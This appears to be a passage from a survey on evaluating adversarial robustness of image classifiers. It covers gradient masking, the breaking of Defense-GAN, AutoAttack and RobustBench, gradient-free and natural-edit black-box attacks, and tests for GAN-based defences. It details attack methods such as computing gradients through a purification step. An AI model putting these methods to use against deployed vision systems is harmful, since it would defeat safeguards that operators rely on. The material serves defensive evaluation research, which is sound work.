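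A classifier's gradient can also become useless by accident. Suppose the right class scores 2 and the only other class scores 0, so the wrong class has a probability of 12%. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the prediction, but it lowers that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual 32-bit number format rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD stops changing the image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

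### The case of Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, use a GAN to clean images before classification. They train a Wasserstein GAN on unaltered images, and the defence then processes each new image x in three steps:

1. Draw ten random latent codes.
2. Adjust each code z in 200 gradient steps to reduce the squared distance between G(z) and x.
3. Give the classifier the closest generated image instead of x.

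The generator has learned to make only clean digits, so the adversarial noise should disappear. Samangouei and colleagues reported MNIST accuracies of 91.6% to 98.9% against attackers with full access, depending on the classifier and the attack. They argued that the defence resists gradient attacks because the attacker has to send the gradient back through all 200 steps.

Their results already gave two reasons for doubt. First, the fast gradient sign method worked better when the attacker computed the gradient on a substitute network than on the defended classifier itself. One classifier's accuracy was 91% to 93% when the attacker used the substitute and 98.8% when the attacker used the classifier itself, and the other three showed the same pattern. Knowing more about the defence should not make an attacker less successful. Second, the Carlini-Wagner attack failed on more than nine in ten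 digits, even though it had no fixed limit on the size of the change and so could have replaced one digit with another.

Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could itself produce adversarial examples. They searched its latent codes for images that were close to a test digit but that the classifier got wrong. The search always succeeded, at an average distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged, but the real one shifts them slightly, which often undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the cleaning step as usual but computed the gradient as if it did nothing. This attack reduced accuracy to 55%.

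Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, later completed the attack. They returned to the latent codes and added random noise τ to each candidate image, so that the result would survive a small shift:

$$\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[L\Big(C\big(G(z)+\sigma\tau/\lVert\tau\rVert_2\big),\,y\Big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2\le 4.0.$$

Here C is the classifier, y is the true label and σ is the noise strength. Accuracy fell to 3% with the settings used by Athalye and colleagues, and to 5% with the original defence's settings.

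The limit of 4.0 is generous, since inking about ten pixels can turn a 1 into a 7 at a distance of 3.2. Some of the successful images may therefore have changed class. Even if they did, Samangouei and colleagues' claim fails, because they had also claimed robustness to an attack with no fixed limit. They had measured how hard it is to compute a gradient through the loop, but an attacker doesn't need that gradient.

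### Start with a standard suite

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack requires no tuning for each new defence. It runs four attacks and counts the classifier as robust on an image only if all of them fail. This matters because different attacks can succeed on different images. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but have no successes in common, the classifier resists both on only 20% of the images.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of twice the perturbation limit and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best image so far. One version uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses

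$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the score of the right class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if all three scores are 100 times larger. Overconfidence therefore can't hide the gradient as it does with the ordinary loss. Across 43 classifiers, changing the loss lowered the average accuracy under attack from 54.0% to 48.5%, while the new step rule gained less than a point over well-tuned PGD with the ordinary loss.

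The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on over 50 published classifiers. They found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two, and the drop was more than ten points for 13 of them. Even a new defence with a small drop needs further testing, because Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test.

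*RobustBench* (2020) is a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each defence, it also lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has established. The ranking excludes defences that make random choices, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop at test time, because no standard attack is reliable against all of them. Defense-GAN runs an optimisation loop from random starting points, so testing it requires an attack designed for it.

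### Attacks that use no gradients

An attack that doesn't use gradients has less information than PGD, so it should succeed less often. The attacker can try random changes and keep those that help, as Square Attack does, or reuse adversarial examples made against another network. If such an attack succeeds more often than PGD, the classifier's gradient is misleading.

A classifier's robustness is suspect if examples made against a different network fool it more often than a gradient attack on the classifier itself. This was true of thermometer encoding before anyone broke it. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 80% under its inventors' own gradient attack but 67% on examples made against a different network. It is just as suspicious if a single gradient step works better than many, or if 100,000 random points within the perturbation limit include adversarial examples that PGD missed.

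### Limits that grow until the classifier fails

The next test raises the perturbation limit until accuracy reaches zero. At a max-norm limit of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so accuracy on ten equally common digits can't exceed 10%. At a limit of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other. If measured accuracy levels off at, say, 40%, the attack is failing and the figures at smaller limits are unreliable too.

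A high number of PGD iterations is weak evidence that an attack is strong. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss stops rising after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues don't cover every case. They therefore object to researchers treating the absence of these signs as proof that a classifier's gradients are sound. Failing one of these checks is good evidence against a defence, but a defence that passes them all still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

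### Kinds of change absent from training

A classifier may resist pixel noise and still fail when colours shift or objects move slightly. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks defences against several kinds of attack, including recolouring and small movements of pixels, with separate rankings for average and worst-case performance. The worst-case ranking matters because a classifier with 60% accuracy under each of four attacks and 0% under a fifth still averages 48%.

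It is a bad result if the classifier does much worse against unfamiliar attacks than familiar ones. In tests by Poursaeed and colleagues, ordinary PGD training failed almost completely against an attack that moved pixels. The unfamiliar attack should change the image in a new way, because a second algorithm for adding pixel noise mainly tests whether the classifier has adapted to the first one.

### A generator tuned after training

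The most relevant test for a classifier trained on generated images is a new generator tuned against the classifier's final weights. Dunn and colleagues' thirty rounds of retraining showed that high accuracy on stored images isn't enough to establish robustness. The tester should freeze the classifier, tune the generator until its success rate levels off, and repeat from several starting points. If the defence contains a generator, the tester should also attack through that one, because attackers broke Defense-GAN this way.

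People then have to label a sample of the images. If the generator fools the classifier on 80% of its images, and people confirm the intended label for 85% of those, the classifier is clearly wrong on 68% of all the images. The classifier has done badly if this share is high while accuracy on the stored images is still good. The tester should also report how long the tuning took, because an unrestricted attack has no perturbation limit to use when comparing results.

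### Putting different measures on one scale

Matyasko and Chau reported an average relative perturbation of 0.272 for their fully connected network. This is a distance of roughly 2.5, since an MNIST digit has a Euclidean length of about 9. Jalal and colleagues instead reported accuracy at a fixed distance of 1.5. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, reached 91.88%. Jalal and colleagues reached 96.26% by also training on pairs of similar generated images that the classifier labelled differently.

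An average distance of 2.5 doesn't show which of the three classifiers is the most robust. If r is the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on an image, accuracy at the limit ε is the share of images with r > ε. (Images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack have r = 0.) The average of r is the area under the curve of these accuracies:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\int_0^{\infty}\Pr(r>\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

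The curve therefore determines the average, but many different curves have the same average. No two MNIST images are more than 28 apart. In the most lopsided case, 96% of the digits would need a perturbation of 1.5 and the other 4% would need one of 28. The average would be about 2.5, and accuracy at a limit of 1.5 would be 4%. If every digit needed a perturbation of 2.5 instead, the average would be the same, but accuracy at 1.5 would be 100%. A real classifier is unlikely to be as lopsided as the first case, but we can't rule it out from the average alone.

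Limits in different norms are also hard to compare. On MNIST, changing every pixel by ε gives a Euclidean distance of 28ε, so a classifier that resists every change within a Euclidean distance of 1.5 also resists any change of up to 0.054 per pixel. Conversely, a classifier that resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel is guaranteed to be robust only within a Euclidean distance of 0.3, because a larger change could alter a single pixel by more than 0.3.

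### Three GAN-based defences under these tests

The table applies the five tests to three defences that train their classifiers with a critic or a generator. "Never taken" means that the defence's published results don't include that test.

| Test | Matyasko and Chau | Rob-GAN | Poursaeed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard suite | never taken; Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool instead | never taken; PGD instead | never taken; 39.4% under PGD, against 56.7% for PGD training |
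| No gradients | never taken | never taken | never taken |
| Growing limits | never taken; average distances only | unfinished; accuracy falls from 81.1% to 30.25% at the largest limit | never taken |
| Changes absent from training | never taken; new attacks, but all on pixel values | never taken | partly passed; well ahead of PGD training, but 28.9% under the perceptual attack |
| Fresh generator | never taken | never taken | never taken; 78.4% against the generator used in training |

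None of the three methods has clearly failed, mainly because none has been put through most of the tests. AutoAttack came out after Matyasko and Chau's paper and the Rob-GAN paper, but before the paper by Poursaeed and colleagues. All three methods produce an ordinary classifier with no cleaning step or loop at test time, so AutoAttack should run on these classifiers without changes.

The most useful further test differs for each defence. Matyasko and Chau base their claim on averages from an attack that can overstate robustness, so they would need to measure accuracy at a fixed distance such as 1.5. Rob-GAN's accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation limit grows, which is a good sign, but nobody knows how it responds to changes in colour or position. Poursaeed and colleagues never changed the weights of their StyleGAN, so tuning the StyleGAN against the finished classifier would test their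 central claim most directly.

### Noise that a classifier accepts as a cat

All of these tests start from a real image or a generator. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead study every image that a classifier assigns to a class with a probability above 90%, whether or not the image shows anything recognizable. They call this set the class's "perceptual manifold". To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the classifier is that confident.

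They then estimate how many directions the samples spread in. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances give d = 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give d = 144/102 ≈ 1.4, because most of the spread is in one direction. In CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers, d is about 10 for real photographs of one class and about 3,060 for the images that an ordinary classifier accepts as that class. Because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension, this gap between classifiers and people is called "exponential misalignment".

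Salvatore and colleagues argue that this gap explains adversarial examples. If the images accepted as "cat" spread through almost the whole space, any picture of a dog must be close to one of them. For a simplified set shaped like an ellipsoid, they estimate the average squared distance from a random point as

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big(0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big)^2,$$

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. In their simulation, this distance falls from about 500 for sets with few dimensions to about 50 for sets that fill the space.

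Robust training shrinks the set of images a classifier accepts. Across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and the most robust had a ratio of about 250. That is still 25 times the ratio for real photographs, and most samples look like noise. The samples looked recognisable only for a few classes with the lowest ratios, such as deer in one highly robust network, where the ratio was 80.

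The evidence is a correlation, since nobody trained these classifiers to reduce the ratio. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the trend, because robust classifiers reach it less easily. They are usually only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they label correctly, while ordinary classifiers often exceed 95%. The simplified model also doesn't explain why classifiers at 250 dimensions still make many mistakes under attack. Its first term is 470 for d = 250 and 510 for d = 10, so shrinking the set from 250 dimensions to 10 would hardly increase the distance.

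The study doesn't test training on natural-looking examples, but it suggests a weakness in using them alone. If a GAN's latent code has 64 numbers, its images can vary in at most 64 independent ways. A classifier could label all of them correctly and still classify static as a 7, because the training never penalises that answer. Norm-bounded noise can change each image in many more directions, and the energy-based methods raise the energy of unrealistic images that the classifier accepts. This is a reason to add natural-looking examples to such training rather than replace it with them. Poursaeed and colleagues' classifier was less accurate under PGD, which is consistent with this.

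### Changes in background, weather and material

Training on pixel noise has the opposite gap, because it doesn't cover realistic changes to a scene. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search for such changes with an image editor that follows written instructions. Their attack sees only the classifier's scores:

1. A language model that can read images looks at the photograph and proposes three edits, one each to the background, the weather and the object's material or colour.
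2. The editor carries them out, and the classifier scores the results.
3. The attack keeps the edit that brings the classifier closest to a mistake and adds the others if they help.
4. The language model proposes new edits based on these results, until the classifier is wrong and the image looks plausible, or the attack has used 100 queries.

On 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, the attack succeeded between 77.9% and 97.7% of the time, depending on which of eight classifiers it targeted. Successful attacks needed only 6 to 14 queries on average. The attack succeeded most often against the two adversarially trained classifiers, at 95.9% and 97.7%. But both are older Inception-type networks, so the result doesn't show how the most robust recent classifiers would do.

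Some edits also cause mistakes on other photographs. Song, Go and Jung took the instructions that had fooled one classifier and applied them unchanged to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. On average, 11 classifiers misclassified between 41.8% and 43.8% of the photographs, depending on which classifier the instructions came from. These figures include mistakes the classifiers would have made without the edits, and an ordinary ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of ImageNet photographs wrong. A better baseline is the same attack without its guided search. Instructions produced that way led to error rates of 26.7% to 31.3%, so the search added 12 to 15 percentage points.

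The main weakness is again that the edited images may no longer match their original labels. The language model that proposed the edits also judged whether they looked natural and kept the main object, and no people checked the results. Some ImageNet classes depend on colour or material. If the editor turns a Granny Smith apple red, it is no longer clearly a Granny Smith, and a classifier that changes its answer may be right. Song, Go and Jung suggest using the edits for adversarial training, but people would first have to check how many edited images keep their labels.
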